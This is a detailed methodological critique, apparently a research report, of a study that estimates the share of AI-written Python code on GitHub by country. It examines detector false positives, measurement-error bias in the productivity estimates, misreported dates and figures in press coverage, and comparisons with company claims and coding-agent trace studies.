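None of the benchmarks measures these effects, because their creators had the same trouble finding recent human code. HybridCodeAuthorship uses files that are at least six years old to ensure they contain no AI code. The human code in CodeMirage comes from a collection dated May 2022. DroidCollection includes later code, and its creators acknowledge that AI may have helped write some of it, so they trained a detector and removed the 7% of human samples it classified with the least confidence.

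That cleaning hardly changed the study's results, but a function that confuses the detector may contain AI code or may come from a person with modern habits. Removing both kinds makes the remaining human code easier to recognize, so a test on it would understate the number of false alarms on GitHub.

The study's country estimates roughly limit how much changes in human coding style could have inflated its results. A uniform worldwide change can't explain why the US estimate is more than twice the Chinese one, which was 12% at the end of 2024. Even if people had written all the Chinese code and style changes had raised the false positive rate by the same amount everywhere, AI's share in the US would still be about 19%. The 19% figure would be too high if American programmers had adopted formatters, type hints or AI-like habits much faster than Chinese programmers.

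### Projects unlike the training code

Code also varies with its purpose. A contest solution is usually short and has few comments, while research code may contain long notes about experiments. A classifier trained on only one kind of human code can mistake another kind for AI code because it looks different from the training examples.

*AICD Bench* tested detectors trained only on contest solutions in Python, Java and C++. In those languages, their average F1 was 0.63 on new contest solutions and 0.20 on research code and general software. When the language also differed, the average was 0.21. Random guessing would have scored 0.46 over the whole test set.

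A detector can do worse than guessing if it puts the same label on nearly everything. *AICD Bench* gives a score of 0.44 for always choosing the larger class, which means this class makes up about 78% of the test set. Always choosing the smaller class would score 0.18. Six of the simpler detectors scored exactly 0.18, so they apparently gave every sample the same label.

That label was presumably "AI". The benchmark's error analysis found human samples that every detector had flagged, but no AI sample that every detector had missed. The researchers found no consistent signs of AI in the wrongly flagged code and concluded that it was ordinary human code that differed from the human examples in training. The contrast may be exaggerated, because no AI sample can escape every detector if some detectors flag everything. But the error analysis agrees with the earlier failure of GPTSniffer, which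 labelled 75% of the human code from an unfamiliar source as ChatGPT's. It also suggests that newer human coding habits would cause false alarms, since they too differ from the training examples.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the same test, without any training on contest solutions, when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The code could therefore be classified to some extent, and the other detectors' poor results came largely from their narrow training.

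Daniotti and colleagues trained on a random sample of GitHub functions and applied the classifier to GitHub, so their situation is much more favourable. *Droid* gives the closest comparison. Its researchers trained the same detector on one kind of code at a time, in all seven languages, and tested it on each kind:

| Training code | General code, mostly from GitHub | Contest solutions | Research and data science |
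|---|---|---|---|
| General code, mostly from GitHub | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Contest solutions | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Research and data science | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The detector trained on general code scored 0.99 on other general code, but only 0.76 on code from research and data science, where Python is especially popular. The study's random sample from 2018 should include some research and data science code, so the drop would be smaller than in the table, but it may include few or no examples of rarer kinds of project.

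*Droid* also shows how much a detector's performance depends on its training data. The original GPTSniffer, trained on Java, scored 0.38 on Python, while the same design scored 0.95 after training on DroidCollection. CoDet-M4's detector had already been trained on Python, but the new training still improved its score from 0.59 to 0.98. Across all languages, the share of human code wrongly flagged fell from 35% to 3% for GPTSniffer and from 62% to 4% for CoDet-M4's detector.

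The study's estimate of 0% for 2020 rules out an error of that size, at least for the mixture of projects that existed then.

The mixture of code on GitHub had changed by the end of 2024, which could still bias the estimate. After ChatGPT's launch, for example, many programmers began to write software that sends requests to language models. Functions in this software can contain whole paragraphs of English instructions, which were rare in code from 2018. *AICD Bench* examined which words influenced detectors' decisions and found that explanatory wording often triggered false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of code. If the study's classifier reacts in the same way, the growth of AI-related software raised the estimate even where people wrote the code themselves. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is limited by how common such functions are.

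The detector can also miss AI code in an unfamiliar project if the model that wrote it had read the project's files and followed its conventions. The check on 2020 can't reveal this problem.

### The authors' replies and outside comment

Daniotti et al. (2026) answer some of these concerns in *Science*. Their matched examples protect well against confusing a topic with AI authorship, but only for topics in the labelled set. Retraining helps with unfamiliar models, although the 29% figure doesn't appear to come from a retrained classifier. They also added later human examples, but too few to show how people wrote code in 2024.

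The researchers' strongest argument that the classifier is detecting AI code is that the US curve rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, while formatters, type hints and the mixture of projects change more slowly. But if the classifier caught only half as much AI code as they assumed, the jumps would appear at the same dates and understate the increase in AI code.

The test on real ChatGPT conversations is the most relevant evidence on edited and mixed code, but Daniotti et al. don't report a test on functions that a developer had changed before saving them.

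*Science* also published a Perspective by Wu and Vasilescu on the work of Daniotti and colleagues. Perspectives explain to scientists in other fields why new research matters. They don't normally report new experiments, so they can't replace an independent test of the classifier.

Other researchers could run such a test by training a close copy of the classifier on the labelled functions in the replication files. They could then apply the copy to the Python samples in DroidCollection and measure both error rates separately for general code, research code, mixtures and each family of AI models.

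## Effects of errors on comparisons between developers

Daniotti et al. also compare groups of developers and estimate how AI affects their output. The preprint's correction formula uses one true positive rate and one false positive rate for all developers. Rates that are right on average are enough to estimate a national total, but comparing groups requires rates that are right for each group.

### A gap created by false alarms

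Suppose newcomers to GitHub and veterans both use AI for 30% of their functions, and the classifier catches 95% of the AI code in both groups. It wrongly flags 5% of the veterans' human-written functions but 10% of the newcomers', perhaps because newcomers follow tutorials and write more docstrings. The researchers don't know the rates differ, so they assume 5% for both groups.

| | Veterans | Newcomers |
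|---|---|---|
| True share of AI-generated functions | 30% | 30% |
| Actual false positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share of functions flagged | 32% | 35.5% |
| Estimate after correction | 30% | 33.9% |

The estimates differ by almost four points, although both groups use AI equally. The same errors can also hide a real difference. If newcomers used AI for only 26% of their functions, their estimate would be 30.1%, and the two groups would look the same.

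Unequal true positive rates also distort comparisons. If veterans edit AI code more heavily, so that the classifier detects only 85% of it, their estimated share of AI code falls from 30% to 26.7%.

### New and experienced developers

According to the paper in *Science*, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code in 2024, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Experience here means years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so someone who had programmed for 20 years before joining in 2024 counts as new.

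False alarms alone are unlikely to have produced the whole gap between newcomers and veterans. Suppose both groups really used AI for 27% of their code, and the usual 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate were right for veterans. To produce the gap, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 17% of newcomers' human-written functions. A false-alarm rate that high in 2019 would have appeared as AI use of about 14% among that year's newcomers, but the scale on the preprint's 2019 chart ends at 8%.

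Many of the newcomers of 2024 learned to program after ChatGPT's launch, so their own code may resemble AI code more than earlier beginners' code did. Two moderate errors would remove most of the gap between newcomers and veterans. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of newcomers' human-written code and detected only 80% of veterans' AI code, the corrected figures would be 33% for newcomers and 32% for veterans.

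Other researchers can check part of this by calculating a false positive rate for each level of experience, because one of the files in *Data from* lists the user's experience next to each function's true label and the classifier's prediction. However, the labelled AI examples came straight from a model, so researchers can't use them to test whether experienced users edit AI code more than newcomers do.

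A survey of 791 professionals by the cloud company Fastly found the opposite pattern. According to Tech.co's *Senior Developers Trump Juniors In AI Use*, nearly a third of developers with at least ten years of experience said AI generated over half of the code they shipped, compared with 13% of those with less than two years. These figures are self-reported, and juniors may have more reason to play down their AI use. The survey also counted people above a threshold instead of averaging their AI use, so it doesn't directly contradict the GitHub result, though it is a reason not to treat the direction of the gap as settled.

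### Averages per developer

The preprint's gender table gives an average adoption rate of 41.4% for women and 39.9% for men. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from men's rate being 4.6 points lower than women's to 1.6 points higher. This rules out a gap as large as the one between new and experienced developers, but women's rate could still be three or four points higher than men's. The researchers inferred gender from first names, and wrong guesses would make a real difference look smaller. If one person in ten in each group belonged in the other, a gap of five points would look like four. The *Science* article also reports no difference between men and women.

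Both averages are far above the preprint's headline estimate of 30.1%. The estimates in the preprint's experience table are similarly high, at 46.6% for the newest developers and 36.4% for those with at least 13 years on GitHub. In *Science*, both figures are more than nine points lower, but they are still about ten points apart.

Weighting could explain part of the difference from the headline figure. That figure counts every function equally, while the tables average over developers, so people who write little code have more influence on the tables. Suppose one developer writes 80 functions, 25% of them with AI, and another writes 20, 60% of them with AI. AI then wrote 32% of the functions, but the average of the two developers' rates is 42.5%.

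Weighting could explain the whole difference only if prolific developers used much less AI than others with similar experience. It wouldn't be enough for veterans to produce more code, because even the most experienced group averages more than 30.1%. The preprint has no breakdown by output that would settle this.

The period covered doesn't explain the preprint's high averages either. The headline figure of 29% describes the end of 2024, when AI use was at its highest, so an average that included earlier months should be lower. The preprint gives the year of its experience analysis only as "202X", apparently a placeholder that the researchers forgot to fill in. Its high averages remain unexplained, but the range of 27% to 37% in *Science* is easier to reconcile with the headline figure.

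### The country ranking

The classifier's true positive rate may also differ between countries, because developers use different AI models. As Daniotti et al. point out, OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and Russia, although many people get around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. DeepSeek had offered models for programming since 2023, and some developers in China were probably using these or other domestic models during the period studied. In the Complexity Science Hub's press release, however, Johannes Wachs dates DeepSeek's breakthrough to after that period and mentions the company as a reason why China's gap may soon close.

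The detector in *AICD Bench* missed far more of DeepSeek's code than of OpenAI's. If the study's classifier caught 80% of AI code in China instead of 95%, the Chinese estimate would rise from 12% to about 14%. If it caught 77%, the estimate would equal Russia's 15%. The estimate would reach the US figure of 29% only if the classifier's detection rate fell to 42%. Differences in detection between models could therefore change the order of countries with similar estimates, but they are unlikely to explain the American lead over China.

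The language of comments may also cause unequal errors. The AI examples in the labelled set came from English descriptions, so their comments and docstrings were probably almost all in English. Some of the human examples from GitHub probably have comments in Chinese, Russian or other languages. The classifier may have learned to treat non-English comments as a sign of human code. If so, it would miss functions that ChatGPT wrote with Chinese comments for a Chinese developer, and the estimate for China would be too low.

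Anyone can use the replication data to check whether false positive rates differ between the six countries, by seeing whether the estimates for 2019 and 2020 are close to zero in all of them.

### How the study measures one developer's AI use

To estimate the effect of AI on output, the researchers needed an adoption rate for each developer at each point in time. In the preprint, they sorted each developer's functions by date and calculated a moving average over windows of eight consecutive functions, with the usual correction. They assigned each commit, including those with no suitable function, to the window closest to it in time, and then averaged the rates by quarter.

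Estimates from a window of only eight functions are very noisy. Suppose a developer consistently uses AI for 30% of functions, and the classifier flags its usual 95% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones. The corrected rate is −6% if the classifier flags none of the eight functions, 8% if it flags one, and 64% if it flags five. The standard deviation is about 18 percentage points. Part of this noise comes from the classifier's mistakes, and part from chance variation in how many of the eight functions the developer wrote with AI.

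The researchers then compared each developer's output in different quarters using this regression model:

```
log(commits + 1) = b × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect
```

The developer effect removes lasting differences between people. If someone always writes docstrings that the classifier mistakes for AI code, the false alarms are the same in every quarter and don't affect *b*. The quarter effect removes changes that affect everyone at once. Therefore, *b* measures whether developers make more commits in quarters when their own estimated AI use is higher. Commits and estimated AI use could also rise together for other reasons, such as a new job that brings both more work and a Copilot subscription.

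### Why noise makes the effect look smaller

On a chart with AI use on the horizontal axis and commits on the vertical axis, noise in the adoption rate moves points to the left or right without changing their height. The cloud of points becomes wider but no taller, so the line that fits it best is flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. In the simplest case:

```
estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + N)
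```

*V* is the variance of the real changes in AI use and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the estimate is half the true effect. The developer effect shrinks the estimate further, because it removes the lasting differences in AI use between people from *V* but leaves most of the noise.

Wider windows reduce the noise. If *V* and *N* are equal with eight functions, *N* falls to 40% of *V* with 20 functions, and the estimate rises from 50% to 71% of the true effect. The researchers tested this in the preprint with windows of up to 20 functions, including only developers with enough functions for the widest window so that every estimate described the same people. The estimated effects on commits and on two measures of experimentation all grew as the windows widened. The researchers chose eight functions for the main results as a compromise, because wider windows blur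 the timing of changes in AI use.

A wide window mixes functions from before and after a change in AI use, so it smooths out some real variation along with the noise. Losing real variation can also make the line steeper. The growth in the estimates is therefore consistent with attenuation bias, but reduced noise may not account for all of it. In *Science*, Daniotti et al. describe their effects as "likely lower bounds" and report that correcting for measurement error increases them substantially.

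### When errors exaggerate the effect

Measurement error reliably pulls an estimate toward zero only if the error is unrelated to output. More generally, *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that using a model's predictions in a regression as if they were ordinary data can bias the results and make the usual confidence intervals invalid.

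Another study in *Science*, on AI and scientists' productivity, illustrates how detection can create a false gain. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) counted a researcher as adopting AI in the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the month before this date can't contain a flagged abstract, and that months without flags tend to be months with few papers. Output therefore seems to rise after "adoption" even if nothing has changed. If the detector flags each paper with 20% probability and the number of papers varies randomly around a constant average (a Poisson distribution), the apparent increase is 25%.

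Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with real papers and found an average increase of about 43% after the first detection. When they flagged papers at random, they still found an increase of about 35%. They found an increase of about 12% even when they applied the detector to data from before ChatGPT.

Daniotti and colleagues measure AI use by the share of AI-generated functions, not by when a developer's first function is flagged. That share doesn't automatically rise when someone writes more code, so this bias doesn't apply to their study. But the classifier's false alarms could still be related to output. A developer who starts a new project may make many commits and write a lot of standard setup code in the same quarter. If the classifier often mistakes such code for AI code, AI will seem to have increased the developer's output.

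### The test on data from before 2022

In the preprint, the researchers checked whether false alarms were more common in busy quarters by repeating the regressions with data from before 2022. Almost all the classifier's detections of AI use in those years were false alarms, apart from some early use of the Copilot preview in the second half of 2021. If false alarms were more common in busy quarters, detected AI use would be associated with higher output in those years too.

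The researchers found no statistically significant relationship, with p-values from 0.05 to 0.22. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so one result was borderline. The stated range doesn't quite match the preprint's table, in which one coefficient is so close to zero that its p-value must be about 0.9.

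An effect may exist even when a result isn't statistically significant. The confidence interval shows which effects the data can rule out. Libraries are packages of ready-made code, and the study treats new libraries and new combinations of them as signs of experimentation. The following table compares the preprint's coefficients for the whole period with those from before 2022.

| Outcome | Whole period | Before 2022 | 95% interval before 2022 |
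|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.073 | −0.108 | −0.28 to 0.06 |
| Library combinations new to the developer | 0.108 | 0.066 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
| Libraries new to the whole dataset | 0.018 | −0.002 | −0.04 to 0.04 |

For commits, the test is fairly reassuring, but it can't firmly exclude a false effect as large as the main result. The estimate from before 2022 is negative, and its interval ends just below the 0.073 found for the whole period. However, the standard errors rely on differences between quarters, and there were at most 12 quarters before 2022. Allowing for so few quarters would extend the interval to about 0.08.

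For library combinations, the test is weak. The false effect before 2022 was more than half as large as the effect for the whole period, and the interval includes values well above 0.108, so the data don't rule out that false alarms produced the entire result. The test also can't detect problems with missed AI code, because there was hardly any AI code before 2022.

### The productivity estimates

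The June 2025 preprint reports that using AI at the US rate increased commits by 2.4%. The *Science* paper reports a 3.6% increase when AI use rises from 0 to 29%. The coefficient in the preprint's table implies an increase of about 2.2% at an adoption rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 3.0%. The later estimate is outside this interval, so the changes between versions moved the estimate by more than the preprint's margin of sampling error.

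Both figures are lower than the productivity gain of 6.0% to 15.7% that Daniotti et al. calculate from earlier experiments at the same adoption rate. They consider measurement error a promising explanation for the difference, but the experiments mostly measured how fast people finished tasks rather than how many commits they made. The study's economic estimate depends on which figure is used. At 3.6%, the researchers value the additional code at $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the US, assuming that Python on GitHub is representative of all code.

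In the *Science* paper, the gain comes entirely from senior developers, whose commits increased by 6.2% at an adoption rate of 29%. The effect for early-career developers was not statistically significant. In the Complexity Science Hub's press release, Simone Daniotti puts this more strongly: "Beginners hardly benefit at all." Corvinus University's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) likewise reports "no meaningful productivity effect" for less experienced programmers. Neither statement follows from a lack of significance. If the estimate for beginners were 2%, plus or minus five points, it would not be significant but would be compatible with a gain as large as that of senior developers.

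Attenuation bias may also be stronger for beginners. If they write fewer functions, each quarterly average is noisier, and a window of eight functions covers a longer period. More false alarms in their code would add further noise. The estimated effect could then be smaller for beginners even if AI helped both groups equally.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used Microsoft's internal usage records, rather than a classifier, to identify when developers began to use AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and found that AI autocomplete increased commits by about 40%. The effects of AI tools were larger for less active developers, which points in a different direction from the Complexity Science Hub study. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because less active developers aren't necessarily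 beginners and adopting a tool isn't the same as moving from 0 to 29% AI-generated code. But usage records avoid the noise of judging a developer's AI use from eight functions, and the much larger estimate is consistent with this noise hiding part of the effect.

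## The date of the 29% figure and later measurements

The 29% estimate describes the end of 2024. Daniotti et al. write in *Science* that their data run from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024, and they repeatedly give that end date for the 29%. In the Complexity Science Hub's press release, Frank Neffke, one of the four researchers, dates it a little more precisely to "the last quarter of 2024". The paper appeared online on 22 January 2026, so the figure was more than a year old when most readers first saw it, and many of them saw it with a different date.

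### Where the other dates come from

The abstract in *Science* gives no date for the 29% estimate. It uses "Currently", which someone reading it in 2026 will naturally take to mean 2026. Daniotti and colleagues wrote "By December 2024" in the abstract of the June 2025 preprint, but they dropped the date during revision. The abstract on the page for the replication files, *Data from*, has "Today" instead. The February 2026 print edition has "Currently" in the abstract and "By the end of 2024" in the summary, both for the same 29%.

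The press release caused more confusion, because it contains several dates:

| Statement in the press release | Date given |
|---|---|
| The US share rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% (opening paragraph) | Early 2025 |
| The US share rose from 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% (key points) | End of 2024 |
| Ranking of the six countries (key points) | Early 2025 |
| Around one-third of new US functions had AI support | End of 2024 |
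| Neffke on growth in the US | Last quarter of 2024 |
| Period shown in the chart | 2019–2024 |

A missing comma may have contributed to the confusion about when the data end. In the release, Johannes Wachs describes DeepSeek's breakthroughs as "released after our data ends in early 2025". As written, this means that the data end in early 2025. A comma after "ends" would make early 2025 the date of DeepSeek's release, which is correct for R1, the model that made the company famous that January. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, an article from Neffke's university, IT:U, uses the first meaning, placing DeepSeek's arrival after the dataset "closed in early 2025", although it dates the US estimate to late 2024. The researchers may also have finished downloading the data in early 2025, but the commits would still be from 2024 or earlier.

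News outlets mostly repeated whichever date they found. Inavate's *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code* copied both "early 2025" and "the end of 2024" from the release. In *AI in software dev*, on the German site heise, Masiero wrote that AI "now" writes almost 30% of Python code in the US software industry, but gave the correct period two sentences later. The Austrian news site Trending Topics changed the date to the end of 2025. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* got the date right. It was unusual in noting that a year had passed since then, but did so only to suggest that the situation in Russia and China had probably changed.

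The wrong date also appears in a German policy brief on AI in software engineering. *KI-basiertes Software-Engineering als Schlüsseltechnologie digitaler Souveränität* (Becker, Bodden and colleagues, July 2026) gives 29% as the share of AI-generated software in the US at the beginning of 2025.

The US share rose by 24 percentage points between 2022 and the end of 2024, about 8 to 12 points a year. If the share kept rising at that pace, dating the 29% to early 2025 would introduce an error of two or three points, which is within the study's other uncertainties. Dating it to the end of 2025 would introduce an error of about ten points, and taking "Currently" to mean the present would introduce a larger one.

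### "One-third" and "code"

The press release also rounds the estimate up. Its title uses "almost one-third", which is defensible, but its text uses "around one-third", which is about four percentage points above 29%.

The release's title refers to "new software code", while the paper's estimate is for Python functions in public GitHub projects. The release's text applies the one-third figure to all newly written software functions in the US. It mentions Python in its description of the data and in the chart caption, but a hasty reader could still conclude that the researchers had measured American software in general, including companies' private code.

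dev.ua's *In two years, the amount of code written by AI has increased*, a Ukrainian report based on an article by ZDNET, goes further. It has the right date, but applies the American figures to the whole world and describes the rise from 5% to almost 30% as a sixfold increase in the volume of AI code. The study measured a share. If programmers also produced twice as much code in total, a sixfold increase in AI's share would mean twelve times as much AI code.

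### Differences between the versions

Some conflicting numbers come from the researchers themselves, who changed the size of the dataset twice:

| Version | US estimate | Commits | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, June 2025 | 30.1% | 80 million | 200,000 |
| Revised preprint, November 2025 | 29% | Over 30 million | 170,000 |
| *Science*, January 2026 | 29% | Over 30 million | 160,097 |

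Older numbers still circulate because journalists also covered the preprint. For example, The Stack reports 80 million commits and 200,000 developers in *US devs most likely to use AI to write code*.

Neither the main text in *Science* nor the description of the replication files explains the changes. Daniotti et al. submitted the paper on 19 June 2025 and the journal accepted it on 29 December, so the November revision came while the paper was under review. Reviewers may have asked for a different sample, or the researchers may have found a problem themselves.

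The number of developers probably last changed because the researchers stopped counting 2018, a year for which they report no estimates. The June preprint reports 70,000 observations from the five countries outside the US, which matches 2,000 developers per country per year over the seven years covered in its abstract, 2018 to 2024. *Science* has 60,000, which matches the six years from 2019 to 2024. Adding about 100,000 US developers gives 170,000 for the preprint and 160,000 for *Science*.

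Both totals may also count some people twice, because the researchers drew a new random sample for each year. They describe the 70,000 in the preprint as "user-year observations", so a developer selected in both 2021 and 2023 would count as two.

The original 200,000 is harder to explain. The methods section of the June preprint mentions about 300,000 users with US locations, and its regressions include about 100,000. Adding the 70,000 from other countries to either number does not give 200,000.

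The number of functions fell more sharply than the number of commits. In June, the researchers scored 31 million functions from 80 million commits, or about 39 per 100 commits. In *Science*, they scored 5 million from 31 million commits, or about 16 per 100. If they had only dropped commits at random, about 12 million functions would have remained, so they must also have changed which functions they kept or how they counted them. The figure 31 million refers to functions in the June version and commits in *Science*, which may be a coincidence or a labeling error in one of them.

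Despite all this, the estimates barely changed. The US figure fell by about one point. The June abstract gives 24.3% for Germany, 23.2% for France, 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China, which round to the figures the researchers published with the *Science* paper. India went from 21.6% to 20%, although the main text of the June preprint already had 20%. This stability suggests that the result doesn't depend on exactly which commits the researchers included. It can't reveal an error in the classifier, because such an error would affect every version.

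The June figures agree with the summary in *Science* on whether Germany or France was ahead, so the press release probably swapped the two countries' figures. The main text in *Science* has "23/24% for Germany and France", and matching the numbers to the countries in that order gives the release's version.

The economic estimate changed far more than the adoption rate. In June, the researchers valued AI's contribution to US coding at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year, compared with $23 billion to $38 billion in *Science*. They calculated it by multiplying the increase in commits by what the US spends on programming work:

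```
June 2025:  2.4% × $400–600 billion   = $9.6–14.4 billion
Science:    3.6% × $637–1,063 billion = $23–38 billion
```

Both inputs to the dollar estimate rose by at least half, so the estimate more than doubled while the adoption rate fell slightly. Naming the version matters more when quoting the dollar figures than when quoting the 29%.

### Company figures as support

Daniotti et al. argue that their estimate may hold beyond open-source Python because it is "remarkably similar" to adoption rates claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. The same argument appears in almost the same words in the preprint, but with Google in place of Amazon.

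The preprint names Google as the second company, but its footnote links to a May 2025 *New York Times* article about programmers at Amazon. The version in *Science* names Amazon instead and cites the same article. The article could discuss both companies, but the researchers don't say what share it reports for either one or what that share measures, so a reader of the paper alone can't tell how close the supposed match is.

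For Microsoft, the paper in *Science* cites a Business Insider article of 30 April 2025 with a headline about AI writing "a big chunk of code" at Microsoft and Google. The day before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said at a Meta conference that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories for some projects. This was a rough spoken estimate, and its range runs from well below the study's 29% to slightly above it.

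Taken literally, Nadella's figure is also a share of all the code in a repository, including code written years ago, while the study counts only functions that a commit created or largely rewrote. If a tenth of a repository's code were new, and AI had written all of the new code and none of the old, AI's share of the repository would be only 10%. Nadella may have meant new code, but then the figure covers an unknown selection of projects in several programming languages.

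The dates also differ, since both press articles appeared four to five months after the study's data end, during a period of rapid growth. If the share for American developers in general was 29% in December 2024 and kept growing at its earlier pace, it would have reached 32% to 34% by May 2025. This difference is small compared with the vagueness of the company figures, but it makes the close agreement look more like coincidence.

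Google's own figure is closer in time to the study's 29%, since both are from the same quarter. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. It is unclear how Google measured this share, and the company had an interest in reporting a high number because it sells AI coding tools, as do Microsoft and Amazon.

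These figures make it plausible that AI wrote a sizeable part of the code at some large technology companies by early 2025. They are too imprecise to distinguish 29% from, say, 20% or 35%, and they don't cover companies that don't build AI. The US estimate could be close to Nadella's range and still be quite wrong for private code in general.

### Later figures and their units

In their July 2026 brief, Becker and colleagues cite Pichai's "over a quarter" for Google next to the 29%. Both figures date from the end of 2024, but side by side they seem to confirm each other as a description of the present. By April 2026, the AI-generated share of Google's new code had already risen to 75%.

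Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed developers and found an average AI share of 42% for 2025. The developers estimated the share themselves, so the figure has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data.

Much of the apparent rise from 29% to 42% could also come from averaging over developers instead of counting functions. The preprint's per-developer averages were already about ten percentage points above its headline estimate.

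Other researchers count projects or commits. The following table lists the main figures in order of date:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | End of 2024 | New or largely rewritten Python functions by US developers in public projects |
| 42% | 2025 | Developers' own estimates of the AI share of their code, averaged |
| 22–29% | 21 February 2026 | Established GitHub projects with at least one trace of a coding agent |
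| 4% | February 2026 | Public GitHub commits by one agent, Claude Code |
| 75% | April 2026 | New code inside Google |

These percentages have different denominators and cover different people, languages and tools, so they don't form a single trend. A line through them would rise, fall almost to zero and then rise sharply, but AI coding did not follow that course.

The two figures from February 2026 best show how the choice of unit affects the result. Slashdot's *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* reports the 4% estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, along with a projection of more than 20% by the end of 2026. The 22–29% figure should be higher because it covers dozens of agents instead of one and excludes small or unpopular projects. But even with the same agents and projects, a share of projects would exceed a share of commits, because a project counts if it has one commit by an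 agent. For example, if ten projects have 100 commits each and agents wrote one commit in each of three projects, agents contributed to 30% of the projects and wrote 0.3% of the commits.

### Traces of coding agents

The estimate of 22–29% comes from Robbes and colleagues, who searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents. They excluded copies of other projects and kept only projects that had at least 10 stars (the site's equivalent of likes), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and that had been active in the three months before they drew the sample in August 2025. These rules remove the vast majority of projects on GitHub, including most student exercises and abandoned experiments.

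The researchers looked for files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which contains instructions for Claude Code, and for mentions of such files in `.gitignore`, which lists files that Git should leave out of the project. They found one or the other in 15,467 projects. They then searched commits and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for the names and labels of known agents. This search found another 12,951 projects, for a total of 28,418, or 22.2%.

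For the upper figure, they estimated how many projects had used agents without leaving any trace. Among the projects with agent files, only 61% also had visible commits by agents. Robbes and colleagues assumed that the same was true of projects without agent files, so that the 12,951 were 61% of the real number:

```
low estimate  = (15,467 + 12,951) / 128,018        = 22.2%
high estimate = (15,467 + 12,951 / 0.61) / 128,018 = 28.7%
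```

This works like the correction for the classifier's errors, with a true positive rate of 61% and a false positive rate of zero. It has the same weakness, because the researchers take the rate from one group and apply it to another. People who keep agent files out of a project may also be more likely to turn off the agent's signature, in which case the real share would be above 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call the high estimate "a very rough approximation".

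The October and April figures can be compared because the team repeated the search on nearly the same projects. The October figure comes from the team's earlier paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the April figure comes from a companion study by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026).

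| Date of the search | Projects with traces of agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Early April 2026 | 26–33% |
| End of May 2026 | 32–38% |

The share roughly doubled in seven and a half months. Part of this growth comes from the method, since a project that used an agent once in 2025 still counts in 2026 even if its developers have stopped using agents. But the share could not have risen so quickly unless other projects had also started using them.

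Agents were far more common in projects started after August 2025. In April 2026, Robbes and colleagues found traces of them in 72–76% of 12,794 such projects. Many of these projects were about AI agents, so their developers were unusually likely to use them. The sampling rules may also have raised the figure, because a project only a few months old had to reach 5,000 lines and 100 commits to qualify, which is easier with an agent. The figure is therefore a poor guide to new projects in general, but the gap between old and new projects is still large, and a sample fixed in August 2025 misses the projects where agents are most common.

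Traces of an agent in a project don't show how much of the work it did. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found no AI-assisted commits in 35% of the projects with agent files. In another 26%, such commits made up less than 5% of all commits since the project adopted agents. The share was above 20% in only 19% of the projects, compared with 41% of the newer projects studied in April.

Agents' share of the changed lines is probably higher than their share of commits, because commits made with an agent's help were larger on average than those by people alone. But developers often combine all the commits from a pull request into one, and the researchers count the result as AI-assisted even if a person wrote part of it.

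### What traces and classifiers each miss

Daniotti et al. estimate that AI wrote 29% of US Python functions at the end of 2024, while Robbes and colleagues found so few traces of agents in 2024 that they dropped the year from their analysis. Both results can be right, because most developers in 2024 used AI through chatbots and autocomplete, which normally leave no marks in a project. A search for traces would have missed nearly all the code that the classifier was built to find.

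For the same reason, the rise in traces since 2025 doesn't all come from new AI use. If a developer used to paste functions from ChatGPT and now has Claude Code write them, the amount of AI code may stay the same while traces appear for the first time. Ideally, the classifier would score the pasted code and the Claude Code output alike.

Traces are rarely wrong. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and found eight clear false positives (2%) and 19 borderline cases. They checked a similar number of pull requests and found one false positive. All of these came from projects with both agent files and agent commits, where a flag is especially likely to be right, so the error rate could be higher elsewhere. It would still have to be much higher to matter as much as the classifier's false positives, which can make up a large share of all flags when AI code is rare.

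Traces also show which tool was used, work in any programming language and don't depend on how people's coding style has changed since 2018. However, a study that relies on traces counts an agent's work as human if the developer has switched off the agent's signature. If developers start removing signatures because they see them as clutter or because projects reject AI contributions, traces could become less common while AI use keeps growing. A classifier doesn't rely on signatures, so their removal wouldn't affect it.

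Google's figures and the search for traces use different units, but each shows steep growth after 2024. AI therefore very likely writes much more than 29% of Python functions in the US now, though neither source can provide the current percentage. Finding it would require scoring functions from 2025 and 2026 in the same way as the earlier ones. Daniotti et al. present their classifier as a way to monitor AI use in real time, but the *Science* paper contains no estimate for either year.

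Agent traces could help with such an update. Commits signed by an agent contain AI-generated functions from real projects, often revised by a developer, so testing a classifier on them would give a more realistic true positive rate than testing it on code straight from a model. Agent traces can't be used to measure the false positive rate, because a commit without a signature may also contain AI code.
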